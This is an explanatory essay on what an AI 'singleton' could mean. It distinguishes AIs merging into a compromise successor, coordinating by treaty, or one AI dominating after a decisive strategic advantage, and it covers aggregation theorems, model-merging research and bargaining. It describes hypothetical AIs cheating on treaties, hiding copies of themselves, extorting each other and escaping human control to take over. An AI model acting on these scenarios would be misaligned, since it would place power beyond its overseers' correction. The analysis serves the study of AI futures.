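# Merger, tight coordination and dominance as different meanings of an AI singleton

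## What a singleton is, and why the word covers different outcomes

In writing about the long-term future, a singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the top and no rivals. The idea comes up most often in debates about artificial intelligence, where some writers expect AI systems far more capable than people to lead to one power in charge of everything, and others expect several powers to last. People who use the word often have different outcomes in mind. One AI might take the place of several. Several AIs might stay separate but all follow one plan. Or one AI, perhaps backed by a government or a company, might overpower everybody else. These outcomes have different causes and dangers, so an argument that one of them is likely may not apply to the others.

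### Bostrom's definition and examples

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) gave the word its political meaning, a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency could prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and could exert effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. These powers don't depend on how the agency came about or what it consists of.

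A singleton has to be supreme only within its reach. On Bostrom's account, many singletons could exist in the universe at once if they were too far apart to affect one another. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within its reach.

His examples of possible singletons include a world dictatorship and a democratic world republic. A friendly superintelligent machine (one that means well and far exceeds human ability) would also qualify if nothing else could threaten it or thwart its plans. So would an "upload", a human mind copied onto a computer and then enhanced to superintelligence, if it achieved world domination. The dictatorship and the upload would rule by force, while the republic would depend on something closer to agreement.

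Bostrom also describes singletons in which nobody is in command. If all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures come to accept fundamentally the same values, he counts those values, together with everyone who holds them, as an "agency" in his broad sense. Shared goals unify this kind of singleton, without conquest or a treaty.

Bostrom's last case is a self-enforcing moral code that requires followers to treat each other better than outsiders. Once enough agents have adopted it, and if they can monitor compliance well enough, joining is in the interest of even those who don't care about the code, so adoption could become universal. If the code is also prescriptive enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour across world society, Bostrom calls the result a singleton. This kind of singleton involves both consent and coercion, because it starts as agreement and spreads by pressure.

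Bostrom groups these outcomes together because each can solve global coordination problems. An arms race is the standard example: every party would be better off if all of them held back, but none can safely do so alone. He suggests that intelligent species with this ability may develop along very different paths from species without it. The broad grouping is sensible for asking whether a civilisation can stop an arms race at all, since it hardly matters then whether a dictator or a common conscience stops it. But the difference matters a great deal for who would still have a say afterwards.

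A singleton doesn't have to be monolithic, either. Bostrom allows that it could contain an enormous variety of independent agents pursuing their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and that its inhabitants or their elected representatives could set its direction. A machine singleton might be nearly undetectable in daily life, enforcing only a few background conditions such as basic security. It might also cultivate internal diversity if that served its ends. We therefore can't tell whether a world has a singleton by counting its agents.

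No example in Bostrom's list describes several agents being replaced by a single agent with combined goals, and this causes trouble later. In the convergent values example, the agents remain separate, and Bostrom doesn't say where the superintelligent machine came from. An AI that several others had built to replace them would fit his definition if it had the two powers, but he does not discuss this case.

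The power to prevent all threats is also hard to reconcile with loose forms of cooperation. An agency that can prevent every internal threat can presumably stop a member from leaving and arming itself. On a strict reading, then, an alliance whose members can leave and become rivals is not a singleton, even if it runs smoothly today. Common values and the moral code avoid this problem, because members who share values don't want to leave and members under the code wouldn't benefit from leaving.

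Later summaries have favoured one meaning or the other. *Singleton*, an entry by Alex_Altair, Zack_M_Davis and colleagues in the wiki of the discussion site LessWrong, mostly describes one actor dominating the rest. Its definition includes the two powers, and its examples are a world government with mind control and surveillance technology, and an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with broad, human-level ability or better) that has rapidly improved itself. Such a singleton may allow diverse forms of organisation within strict limits, or it may destroy civilisation on coming to power.

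Pablo, who created the Effective Altruism Forum's topic entry on singletons, requires only that humanity behave "roughly like a coherent agent". Well-coordinated states could meet that standard even if nobody could coerce anyone else. A tyrant who held both of Bostrom's powers and could crush any revolt might still fail to meet it if his subjects quietly pursued different goals.

### The singleton hypothesis

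Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. He calls this an open question but thinks the hypothesis is more likely true than not.

His first reason is that people have organised themselves at ever higher levels, from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms, city-states and nation states to today's multinational organisations and regional alliances. Continuing this trend would lead to a singleton. He also lists technologies that could help a singleton form, including surveillance, reliable lie detection, mind control, better communication and AI. A breakthrough in AI or in molecular nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom) might also give one agency a decisive lead, which it could use to keep everyone else from catching up. Support for a singleton could grow gradually as the problems that only a singleton can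 solve become more pressing, or quickly after a catastrophe. He notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars.

These grounds favour different outcomes. The decisive lead points towards one actor overpowering the others, while growing support after a catastrophe points towards agreement. The historical trend is harder to interpret, because states grew by conquest as well as by consent, and the most recent steps are arrangements that members can leave, as the United Kingdom left the European Union in 2020. Bostrom suggests that technology may affect different types of singleton differently, as wider use of cryptography could hinder those that depend on strong central control. He also thinks that a singleton might be perpetually stable once formed, if its security technology could suppress every internal challenge. That argument applies to an order with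 an effective enforcer (a party or system that makes others keep to the arrangement), but much less to one that lasts only while its members find it worthwhile.

The singleton hypothesis could therefore come true in almost any of the ways on Bostrom's list. Someone who gives it a probability of 80 per cent might expect one power to conquer the rest, or might expect a world government under an agreed constitution.

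### Agents, utility functions and poles

In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses its actions by how well they serve its goals. A person is an agent, and a company or an AI system can be one. Theorists often represent an agent's goals by a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number. The agent then takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of these numbers weighted by the probability that the action leads to each outcome.

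An AI whose goal is to preserve a wetland might assign a value of 100 to saving all of it, 50 to saving half and 0 to losing it. It would then prefer a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of saving everything and a 40 per cent chance of losing it all to a plan that is certain to save half, because the gamble has an expected value of 60. This is an idealisation, since neither people nor today's language models have an explicit table of such numbers. But it lets us define "one set of goals" exactly, as one ranking of outcomes with one set of numbers behind it.

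Writers on AI also borrow the terms "unipolar" and "multipolar" from international relations. In a unipolar outcome one top power shapes the future, and in a multipolar outcome several do. It is hard to say what counts as a pole. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a forum post in favour of taking decentralised futures more seriously, applies "unipolar" to a scenario where power is concentrated in a human institution, because AI companies collaborate closely with the government or it nationalises them. The post also applies the term to a scenario where an AGI singleton escapes human control and all human institutions lose power.

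The same world can contain different numbers of agents, sets of goals and powers. If a thousand copies of one AI run in data centres across the world with identical goals, there are a thousand agents but one set of goals. Whether there is one power depends on whether the copies act together and on who could stop them.

A forum exchange about AI takeover shows how easily the word's meaning shifts. One commenter defined "multipolar" as a situation with several agents whose values differ in more than trivial ways, however well or badly they bargain. But if the AIs cooperated so fully that they unified into one compromise agent, the commenter would call the situation unipolar. The definition doesn't specify how much cooperation turns a multipolar world into a unipolar one. The commenter recognized this difficulty and granted that one could also call a world of many AIs unipolar if they had all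 accepted an overarching system of government.

The second commenter wanted to distinguish unipolar from multipolar by whether serious conflict was a real possibility. They thought that takeoff, the period in which AI pulls ahead of human ability, would more likely than not be unipolar. Their "unipolar" included the case in which one AI, or one family of copies, gets well ahead, and the case in which several AIs have values so similar that cooperation among them would not seriously break down. Asked to use the first commenter's definition, they agreed that a *multipolar* takeoff was more likely than not, without changing their forecast of events.

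### Merger, tight coordination and dominance

Naming such cases by what has happened to the agents helps keep them apart. Suppose two AIs each control half of the world's data centres. One wants to build as many power stations as possible, and the other wants to preserve wetlands.

**Merger** means that one agent with one set of goals replaces several, and no original party keeps separate control. The two AIs might jointly build a successor AI, hand it all their resources and shut themselves down. The successor would maximise a weighted combination of their two utility functions, so it would care about both power stations and wetlands. There would no longer be a separate wetland AI that could object to a particular dam.

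**Tight coordination** means that the agents keep their own goals and some power to withdraw, but act on one joint plan. The two AIs might sign a treaty that assigns every river valley to one use or the other, with inspections on both sides. Someone who saw only the construction schedule might not be able to tell this from a merger, but the wetland AI still exists and still has the goal of getting more wetland than the treaty gives it.

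**Dominance** means that one actor can impose its will on all others and prevent any challenge, whether or not the others survive. The power-station AI might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination, and then build where it likes. It could destroy the wetland AI or tolerate it on a small reserve. If the wetland AI survives, its goals may be unchanged, but it can no longer act on them without permission.

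### Five test questions

When an author predicts or recommends a singleton, a few questions will usually show which of these outcomes they mean. The table gives the answers that each outcome implies in its pure form.

| Question | Merger | Tight coordination | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many separate sets of goals remain? | One, where the parties had several | As many as the members bring | Any number, but only the dominant actor's must prevail |
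| Can a member exit? | No, since no separate party remains | Yes, usually at a cost | Only if the dominant actor permits it |
| Who decides when members disagree? | The merged agent, by its one ranking | A procedure that the members accepted | The dominant actor |
| Can anyone outside resist? | Possibly, if others stayed out | Possibly, if others stayed out | No |
| What changes if relative power shifts? | Nothing between the former parties | Members may renegotiate or leave | The dominant actor prevents such a shift, or loses its position |

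The question about goals is how many rankings guide decisions, not how many things an agent values. A merged agent that cares about both power stations and wetlands has one ranking. Copies of a single AI also share one ranking, provided the copying preserved their goals. It is less safe to assume that separately trained AIs share one, because small differences in training could produce different values.

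Exit means a member's ability to leave a joint arrangement and pursue its own goals again, so a right to leave is not enough. The wetland AI has no exit if its treaty contains a withdrawal clause but it has already transferred its data centres to a common pool and cannot take them back.

Disagreement can reveal how agents with a joint plan make decisions, but they may go for years without disagreeing. One then has to ask whether, in a dispute, they would vote, bargain, turn to an arbiter, or find that one of them had been deciding all along.

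Whether outsiders can resist a group depends on the group's position in the world and can't be determined from its internal structure. If two out of ten AIs merge completely, there is still no singleton, because eight others remain. If all ten merge and nobody else can oppose the result, the merged agent is also dominant. Merger and tight coordination describe how the members of a group relate to one another, while dominance describes how one actor relates to everyone else, so more than one of them can occur in the same world.

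When a treaty and a merger produce the same behaviour, the question about power distinguishes them most clearly. Suppose the wetland AI discovers a way to double the output of its computers. Under the treaty, it can now threaten to leave unless it gets more valleys. If the two AIs had merged the year before, the discovery would belong to their successor, which would use it for power stations and wetlands in the proportions already fixed.

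## Merger, in which one agent replaces several

### Why merging might cost AIs less than trading

Two companies that want to cooperate can either trade or merge. Dai (2008) compared the costs of each in *trade or merge?*, a message to a mailing list about advanced AI. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss good deals because neither knows everything the other knows. Merging removes some of these costs but raises "agency costs", the losses from staff pursuing their own ends. For example, a purchasing manager might give contracts to a friend. These losses grow after a merger because a bigger company has more managers to watch.

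Dai thought that merging might be much more attractive to AIs than it is to companies. Two AIs could create a third that tries to maximise a compromise utility function, a weighted average of their own, and then give it all their information and physical assets. The new AI would have no other goals, so nobody would have to supervise it afterwards. The original AIs would only need to check, while building it, that it would pursue the agreed function.

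Dai thought such a check would be much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. He didn't explain why, but one likely reason is that an existing AI could show inspectors one program and run another. If two AIs assemble a new one together, both have watched it since it was a blank machine. They also need to do the check only once, whereas a treaty between the power-station AI and the wetland AI needs inspectors for as long as it lasts. Dai inferred that a society of AIs might merge voluntarily into a singleton.

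Checking once is also riskier than checking every year. An inspector who overlooks a secret data centre this year may find it next year, and in the meantime the wetland AI still has its own resources. If the two AIs misjudge their successor, they will already have given it all their resources, and neither will exist to correct the mistake. How much effort merging saves therefore depends on how reliable a single check can be.

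### The steps of a merger

A participant in a later forum discussion described the procedure in four steps. The AIs bargain over a design, build the new AI in a place that both monitor, gradually transfer all their resources to it, and shut themselves down.

The parties have to agree on how much the successor will care about each one's goals, and threats can affect the result. The participant argued that the AIs would take into account the likely outcome of a war and the damage it would do, without fighting it. If one AI could destroy half of what the other values, the successor would give more weight to the first AI's goals. A sceptic replied that this would reward AIs for building destructive weapons or pretending to have them, as North Korea is said to have done by parading wooden missiles. A weaker party might also drag out the talks while it grew stronger.

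Secrets make the bargaining even harder. Suppose the power-station AI claims it would win a war, but says explaining how would give the advantage away. The wetland AI could commit to accepting a smaller share if an agreed check confirms the claim, for instance by building that promise into the successor while the other AI watches. Another participant objected that the check would work only if both sides opened all their information to a neutral arbiter that controlled the relevant resources. The AIs would then need something very like the merged AI before they could start bargaining over it.

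When Dai wrote about verification, he meant the step in which the AIs jointly monitor the successor's construction. They can then transfer their resources to it in instalments. If each AI hands over one data centre at a time to a successor that already pursues the compromise, an AI that stops halfway will face both its old rival and the successor. The participant who proposed the four steps thought the AIs could design the whole process so that any deviation would help the other side. During the transfer, both AIs reach a point where they can no longer back out, although they are still running.

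The sceptic considered a simultaneous shutdown an obvious chance to cheat, since an AI that stayed on while the other shut down would have no rival left. Transferring resources first reduces this danger, because the remaining AI would have little to act with. But software is easy to copy, so each party would also want proof that the other had not hidden a copy of itself with a few resources, and that requires checking an existing AI, which is hard.

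Dai also considered minds that can't merge in this way but can modify themselves. They could agree to rewrite their own goals to match a combined utility function. He thought this would work as well as merging, as long as somebody, such as a trusted third party, could verify and enforce the agreement. With three groups A, B and C, C could watch while A and B rewrite themselves. That would leave two groups, A–B and C, with no third party to watch them. The process might therefore stop with two groups, which Dai called "borgs", and never reach a singleton.

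This worry applies much more to rewriting than to joint building, because each party to a rewriting must find out what an existing mind has become. The third party, C, may prefer that the rewriting fail, because it will have to deal with the combined A–B afterwards.

### Choosing the weights

Suppose AIs A and B have built their successor, and it must choose between three options. Option X is worth 10 to A and nothing to B. Option Z is the reverse, and option Y is worth 7 to each.

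| Option | Value to A | Value to B | Weighted sum, 0.5 on each | Weighted sum, 0.8 on A and 0.2 on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| Y | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Z | 0 | 10 | 5 | 2 |

If the weight on A is *w* and the weight on B is 1 − *w*, the weighted sum is 10*w* for X, 7 for Y, and 10(1 − *w*) for Z. The successor therefore chooses X if *w* is above 0.7, Z if *w* is below 0.3, and Y if *w* is between them, as it is when the weights are equal.

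If the weight on A is 0.71, B therefore gets nothing despite its weight of 0.29, so a weight is not a share of the proceeds. Bargaining that moves the weight on A from 0.4 to 0.6 has no effect on the outcome, but B loses everything if it moves from 0.69 to 0.71. With more options between X and Y, the successor's choices would change more gradually. But if an AI's goals take a lot of resources to satisfy, a merged agent could still give them substantial weight and never act on them.

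The two AIs also have to settle the weights and the scale of their utility functions together, because weights mean nothing without an agreed scale. Multiplying all the numbers in a utility function by three does not change the preferences it represents. If B's numbers were 0, 21 and 30 instead of 0, 7 and 10, B would make the same choices. But equal weights would now give X a sum of 5, Y a sum of 14 and Z a sum of 15, so the successor would choose Z.

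### Harsanyi's theorem

A merged agent could combine two sets of goals in ways other than a weighted sum, such as always helping whichever party is worse off. The standard argument for a weighted sum is a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi. *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Harsanyi, 1955) is about how a society should weigh its members' interests, but a merged AI can take the place of the society in the theorem.

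The theorem has three conditions. The parties and the merged agent all maximise expected utility. They all assign the same probabilities to the possible results of each option. Whenever all the parties are indifferent between two options, the merged agent is too. Then the merged agent's utility function is a weighted sum of the parties' utility functions, plus a constant that doesn't affect its choices. Somewhat stronger conditions of the same kind ensure that every party's weight is positive.

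The indifference condition rules out always favoring the worse-off party. Suppose a new option V gives A and B 5 each. A fair coin toss between X and Z also gives each an expected payoff of 5, so both are indifferent between V and the toss. But one party always ends up with nothing after the toss, so an agent that scores every result by the smaller of the two payoffs would give the toss 0 and V 5, and would prefer V. A weighted sum values V and the toss equally, whatever the weights.

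The mathematician Andrew Critch gave a geometric version in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), for two players, A and B, who build a machine to act for both of them. Critch looked for Pareto-optimal policies, meaning plans of action that nobody can improve for one player without making the other worse off. Each possible policy is a point whose coordinates are A's and B's expected utilities. Because the machine can also randomise between policies, these points fill a shape without dents. At every Pareto-optimal point on the shape's outer edge, a straight line touches the shape, and the slope of that line gives the weights. Moving along the edge from Y to X, A gains 3 and B loses 7. These balance when the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, which is why the choice flips at 0.7.

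Pareto optimality alone is a weak requirement. As Critch points out, a machine that serves one player and ignores the other satisfies it. Each party also has a fallback, the result it expects if talks fail. Suppose A could get 8 on its own and B could get 1. A would refuse Y, which gives it only 7, and B would refuse X. Both would gain from a machine that tosses a coin to choose between X and Y, which is worth 8.5 to A and 3.5 to B.

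However, no choice of weights guarantees that coin toss. If the weight on A is above 0.7, the machine prefers X, and if it is a little below 0.7, the machine prefers Y. At exactly 0.7, it is indifferent between X, Y and every gamble on the two, so the merger agreement would have to specify the gamble as well as the weights. Critch lists this as an unsolved problem and suggests adjusting the utility functions slightly so that the edge curves and each point on it has its own weights.

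The condition about probabilities is the most likely to fail in practice. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, explain that everybody in Harsanyi's setting faces the same lotteries, so people can differ only in what they want. But much real disagreement is about facts. They give the example that everyone wants peace and prosperity, but people have very different views about how to get there. Zuber (2015), in *Harsanyi's theorem without the sure-thing principle*, tried to extend the theorem to many other models of choice under uncertainty and found that consistent aggregation is impossible unless everyone, including the decision-maker for the group, maximises expected utility and holds the same beliefs.

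### When the parties disagree about the facts

Critch's main result is that when two players hold different beliefs, a Pareto-optimal machine must shift its priorities over time towards the player whose beliefs better predicted what the machine has observed. After each observation, the machine multiplies each player's weight by the probability that player had given to that observation. It can then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.

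Suppose A thinks there is a 90 per cent chance of rain tomorrow, B thinks there is a 10 per cent chance, and they start with equal weights. If it rains, A's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and B's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, which rescale to 0.9 and 0.1. If it stays dry, A ends up with 0.1 and B with 0.9. Now suppose each makes the same prediction for the following day, regardless of the first day's weather. After a rainy first day, a second day of rain would raise A's weight to about 0.99, and a dry second day would return both weights to 0.5.

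Good forecasting gets A more of what it wants because A and B would both choose this arrangement in advance. Suppose the machine will pick X, Y or Z after it has seen the weather, and that neither A nor B cares about the weather itself. With shifting weights, it picks X if it rains and Z if it doesn't. A is 90 per cent sure of rain, so it expects 0.9 × 10 = 9 from this plan. B is 90 per cent sure of a dry day, so it also expects 9. A machine that keeps equal weights picks Y whatever the weather and gives each of them 7.

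No fixed weight can match the shifting plan, because choosing X requires a weight on A of at least 0.7 and choosing Z requires one of at most 0.3. Critch shows the same thing with an example about a cake. Alice and Bob each value half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90 per cent sure that their robot will see a red cake, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will see a green one. If the robot gives Alice the whole cake when it looks red and Bob the whole cake when it looks green, each expects a value of 27, whereas splitting the cake gives each 20.

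The machine is in effect settling a bet. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives the example of two people who bet 100 dollars on Michael Jackson's year of birth. The year doesn't affect anything else either of them does, but it matters to whoever is holding the money.

In the general form of the result, the machine scores each possible action for A and for B, and chooses the action with the highest total. To get A's score, it multiplies A's starting weight by the probability that A's beliefs gave to everything observed so far, and then by the utility that A would expect from the action. It calculates B's score in the same way. The machine thus judges what is good for each player by that player's own beliefs. Harsanyi's fixed weights are the special case in which the two players share the same beliefs, so every observation multiplies both weights by the same number and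 their ratio never changes.

The merged agent follows one rule from the beginning, which is a reason to treat it as having one set of goals even though its weights shift. Critch shows that it behaves exactly like a single agent that is unsure which of two packages is correct: A's account of the world together with A's utility function, or B's account together with B's. The starting weights are its initial probabilities for the packages, and it updates them by Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise probabilities on new evidence. Critch calls this a fiction, since nothing in the world makes A's goals correct when it rains. When the parties to a merger disagree about the facts, they fix the rule in advance, and the weights may change later.

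The rule suits a merger better than a treaty. After a day of rain, B would like the old weights back. If B still exists and has kept its resources, it may withdraw, and A should have foreseen this when it made the bet. After a full merger, B no longer exists as a separate party, so it cannot withdraw. Critch and Russell note that such contracts work only if the parties remain willing to uphold them after the bets are settled. They leave the case in which the parties keep some control over the system to future work.

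The result also assumes that both players know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If B knows that A owns a weather station, B should take A's forecast seriously, and most of the disagreement may disappear before they build anything. Critch suggests that players might trade information for weight. He also warns that they may misreport their beliefs or exaggerate how well they would do without a deal to get better terms.

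### Averaging the beliefs instead

Dai proposed a different treatment of beliefs in a closing note to his 2008 message. The merged AI would average the original AIs' prior probabilities as well as their utility functions. In the weather example, with equal weights, it would put the chance of rain at 50 per cent. The weather does not affect the value of X, Y or Z, so this AI would always choose Y. A and B would get 7 each, although each could have expected 9 from the bet. By Critch's standard, averaging therefore leaves both parties worse off according to their own beliefs.

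Gilboa and colleagues defend averaging by questioning whether such bets are worth respecting. They imagine two gentlemen considering a duel. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing, which is fatal, at −5. If each is 85 per cent sure that he will win, each expects 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.10 and prefers to fight. They agree only because their beliefs contradict each other, and Gilboa and colleagues deny that such agreement is enough for a society to approve of the duel. They require the group to be indifferent between two options when all its members are, but only if the members agree on the probabilities of each option's results. They prove that such a group must combine both utilities and probabilities linearly, as Dai's rule does. With equal weights, an averaging group values either result of the duel at −2 and prefers that nobody fights.

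But two AIs negotiating a merger are in the gentlemen's position and have no reason to take society's view. Each wants the successor it expects to serve it best, which is the one that settles the bet. Averaging would appeal to them more if they wanted protection from their own overconfidence or couldn't trust each other to report beliefs honestly.

Another drawback of averaging is that the result depends on when the parties merge. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) adds a third possibility to the duel, that the second gentleman has a better weapon. The first gentleman gives a probability of 0.85 to being the stronger man, 0.05 to his opponent being stronger, and 0.10 to his opponent having a better weapon. The second gives the same possibilities 0.15, 0.15 and 0.70. The averages are 0.50, 0.10 and 0.40.

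Now both learn that there is no better weapon. If they had already merged, their successor would update its averaged probabilities to about 0.83 and 0.17. If they update separately and then merge, the averages are 0.72 and 0.28. With the utilities in Dietrich's version, where the second gentleman doesn't mind dying, the group that merged early now favours the duel and the group that merged late opposes it, even though both have the same members and the same evidence.

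Dietrich proves that, under mild conditions, only one kind of rule avoids this. It averages utilities in the ordinary way but combines probabilities geometrically. Each probability is raised to a power that reflects its owner's weight, the results are multiplied together, and the products are rescaled to add up to 1. An AI that merges only once could use ordinary averaging for probabilities too, since it would update correctly from then on. But its original members would have a motive to hurry or delay the merger whenever they expected news.

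### AIs without an explicit utility function

This arithmetic assumes that A and B have explicit utility functions to combine, and critics of the merger idea object that advanced AIs may well not have them. A neural network stores what it has learned in billions of numerical parameters, and nobody can identify the ones that rank outcomes. One critic compared hoping that AIs will coordinate by reading each other's code to hoping that people will coordinate by looking at each other's brain scans.

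The theorems require only that an agent's choices be consistent enough for some utility function to describe them, so the agent doesn't need an explicit one. If the choices are less consistent than that, Zuber's result suggests that no rule for combining them will satisfy the usual conditions. The merger procedure, however, requires an explicit goal, because the parties have to agree on it and verify that the new AI has it.

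Dai answered the objection in a forum discussion, about a decade after his original message. He thought the AIs could merge without writing down their utility functions, by isolating the parts of their networks that do the evaluating and building a system that optimises for a weighted average of those parts' outputs. He conceded that they would probably have to look inside the parts to bargain over the weights, since the outputs alone don't determine the scale. If some AIs' evaluating parts were too entangled with everything else to isolate, he expected AIs with cleanly separable goals and nearly the same intelligence to outcompete them, because they could merge and coordinate better.

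The last step is the weakest because it assumes that having separable goals makes an AI only slightly less capable, and that the ability to merge is worth more than the capability lost. Dai also gave a more general argument, that designers will be able to explore a far wider range of minds than biological evolution did, and that competition will favour those that coordinate well. Another participant replied that cooperation doesn't always win, since an agent that benefits from others' cooperation without cooperating itself does better still. Dai had in mind cooperation with some mechanism that makes it mutual, which answers the point about free-riders but requires the AIs to have the mechanism already.

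Another reply does not rely on utility functions. Two AIs could negotiate and jointly build a successor whose values are a compromise between theirs. They might agree on what the successor should do in thousands of hard cases, and then train it until it does so. That would still be a merger, but the check would be weaker, because the successor might pass every agreed test and behave differently in a case that nobody had thought of. Dai's argument that verification takes little effort is much more convincing for an AI with a written goal than for one trained on examples.

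### Merging trained neural networks

Engineers already do something that they call model merging. As Song and Zheng (2026) explain in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, it combines the parameters of several trained networks into a single network without further training. The simplest method is to average them, parameter by parameter. (Engineers also call parameters "weights", but these have nothing to do with the weights in a compromise utility function.)

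Averaging works best when the networks share a starting point. Developers usually train a large general model first and then fine-tune copies of it, training them a little further for particular purposes. Fine-tuning changes the parameters only slightly, so the copies stay close together. According to Song and Zheng, if a network's error varies smoothly with its parameters, the averaged network's error exceeds the average of the two original errors by at most a constant times the square of the distance between the two networks' parameters.

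Averaging networks that developers trained separately from scratch usually ruins performance. The units in a layer can stand in any order as long as their connections move with them, and ten units already allow 3,628,800 orders, so two separately trained networks may do the same job with unrelated internal arrangements. Methods that first match up the corresponding units have had some success. *Rethinking Heterogeneous LLM Merging* (2026) reports that even models of different sizes can be averaged directly, but the experiments used only Alibaba's Qwen family. The averaging worked when one model made up a small part of the mix, and gains on some tasks came with losses on others. Merging rival AIs from different companies would be much harder.

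Some recent experiments come closer to merging goals, because they combine networks trained to score well on different measures. *MapReduce LoRA* (2025) combines versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5. One was trained for PickScore, which predicts which images people will like, and another for GenEval, which tests whether an image contains what the user asked for.

The PickScore version alone scored 23.36 on PickScore and 0.76 on GenEval. A mixture with 40 per cent of the GenEval version scored 22.74 and 0.83. Both did better than the original model, which scored 21.78 and 0.68. The scores in between changed gradually with the mixing ratio.

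*Merge and Guide* (2025) is more directly relevant to Dai's reply about isolating the evaluating parts. It tested value models, which are separate networks that guide a language model as it writes by predicting how well a piece of text will score. A merged value model performed about as well as a weighted combination of the separate models' predictions, although the separate models did slightly better in one trade-off involving humour, with one type of value model. So averaging the parameters of two evaluators can work nearly as well as averaging their predictions, at least when the evaluators are already separate networks, whereas Dai's AIs would first have to extract theirs.

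Other results are less encouraging. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026) points out that merging never evaluates the weighted objective, so a merged model is not guaranteed to behave like one trained on that objective. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) describes such a failure. The researchers mixed a model trained to judge images with the general model it came from, hoping to preserve the general model's visual understanding. The mixture scored lower on visual understanding than a weighted average of the two models' scores, and the unmixed judge remained the best at predicting preferences.

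Researchers have tried to reduce such interference before and during merging. *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026) trains each model on a mixture of data weighted towards its own speciality, so that the models are compatible when merged. *MAPES* (2026) criticises existing methods for relying on the size of parameter changes, and also considers which changes improve a model's agreement with each value. Two AIs that planned to merge by averaging might likewise have to prepare during training, long before they had agreed on anything.

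In all these experiments, people choose the networks and the mixing ratio. No AI bargains for a larger weight, checks the result or gives up resources, and the original models still exist afterwards. The experiments show that engineers can blend some trained tendencies with little compute, but not that two agents with opposed goals could agree to be replaced. A merged model can also inherit unwanted traits, and *Rethinking Heterogeneous LLM Merging* warns that these may include unsafe behaviour.

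The failures don't count heavily against Dai either, since he never said the third AI must come from averaging the first two. Two AIs could train a new network from scratch on their agreed weighted objective. That would take far more computing power than averaging parameters, and they would still have to find out whether the network had acquired the objective.

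## Tight coordination among agents that stay separate

Two AIs that don't want to stake everything on a jointly built successor can instead sign a treaty and keep their own goals, their own data centres and some ability to leave. A treaty needs both parties' consent for as long as it lasts, whereas a merger needs it only until they have handed over their resources. So each AI must keep expecting to do better inside the treaty than outside it, even after one of them has grown stronger or found a way to cheat.

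### Bargaining and enforcement

A participant in the forum debate about merging divided every conflict into bargaining, which picks one of the many Pareto-optimal joint plans, and enforcement, which stops the parties from cheating on it. The participant thought enforcement would be easy enough for AIs, and that most methods, such as inspecting each other's code, would allow the same set of outcomes. Bargaining looked harder, because people had repeatedly tried and failed to find a fair way to choose among the plans. The hardest part was distinguishing bargaining from extortion.

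Suppose the wetland AI threatens to flood a valley unless it gets two other valleys. If it wanted to flood the valley anyway, giving it the other two in return for stopping is an ordinary trade. If it would flood the valley only to get the other two, the threat is extortion, and giving in would invite more threats. The demand is the same in both cases, so the power-station AI has to work out what its neighbour would have done if they had never talked. Greater intelligence on both sides doesn't obviously help, since it would make the extortionist more capable as well as the victim.

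Another participant thought that enforcement was usually the bigger obstacle, at least among people. In large companies, staff shirk and build private empires because nobody can enforce a deal in which everyone stops. The first participant gave war as an example of failed bargaining, since two sides that both knew who would win could settle without fighting (the political scientist James Fearon has a well-known account of war similar to this).

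The reply gave an example in which countries A and B both know that A would conquer B with a probability of 0.9, and that a war would cost each of them a trillion dollars. They could roll a ten-sided die instead and let A take over B on nine of the ten faces. But if nobody can enforce the result, A will go to war anyway when it loses the roll. B's chance of being conquered then rises to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, so B should refuse to roll. A bargain that both sides would prefer to war is useless if they can't enforce it. If AIs do become good at enforcement, they will still have to solve the problem of bargaining.

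Being good at enforcement can also make bargaining worse. *The Commitment Races problem*, a forum post, argues that agents who judge actions by their consequences may want to commit themselves as early as possible, sometimes with disastrous results. The power-station AI might irreversibly program itself to reject any treaty that gives it less than 70 per cent of the valleys, hoping the wetland AI will give in. If the wetland AI has just committed itself in the same way to getting at least 50 per cent, no treaty is possible, although both would have preferred almost any division to a war.

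Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes a more cautious approach. An agent can make partial commitments early, for instance by handing its remaining decisions to a successor, and choose its final program only after learning more. The agents could learn of each other's commitments through a server that both trust. In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, Torges doubts that we can safely leave the problem to the AIs. He argues that bargaining between AI systems could fail catastrophically even if each system is aligned, that is, does what its developers intend. He thinks the developers are better placed to coordinate beforehand, for example by building separate systems that are compatible with one another.

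An agreement made before the parties know which of them will dominate is easier to negotiate but harder to enforce. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree to share future resources while neither knows which of them would otherwise dominate. A fair split is attractive to both because either might turn out to be the loser. However, the eventual winner will have the most to gain from breaking the deal and the most power to do so.

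### Retaliation in repeated dealings

The simplest way to enforce a plan is to stop cooperating with anyone who breaks it. Suppose that every year each AI can either respect the treaty or secretly build in the other's valleys. The payoffs, with the power-station AI's first, have the form of a prisoner's dilemma:

| | Wetland AI cooperates | Wetland AI cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Power-station AI cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
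| **Power-station AI cheats** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the two AIs meet only once, each does better by cheating, since it gets 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other cheats. Both therefore cheat and get 1, although both would have got 3 by cooperating.
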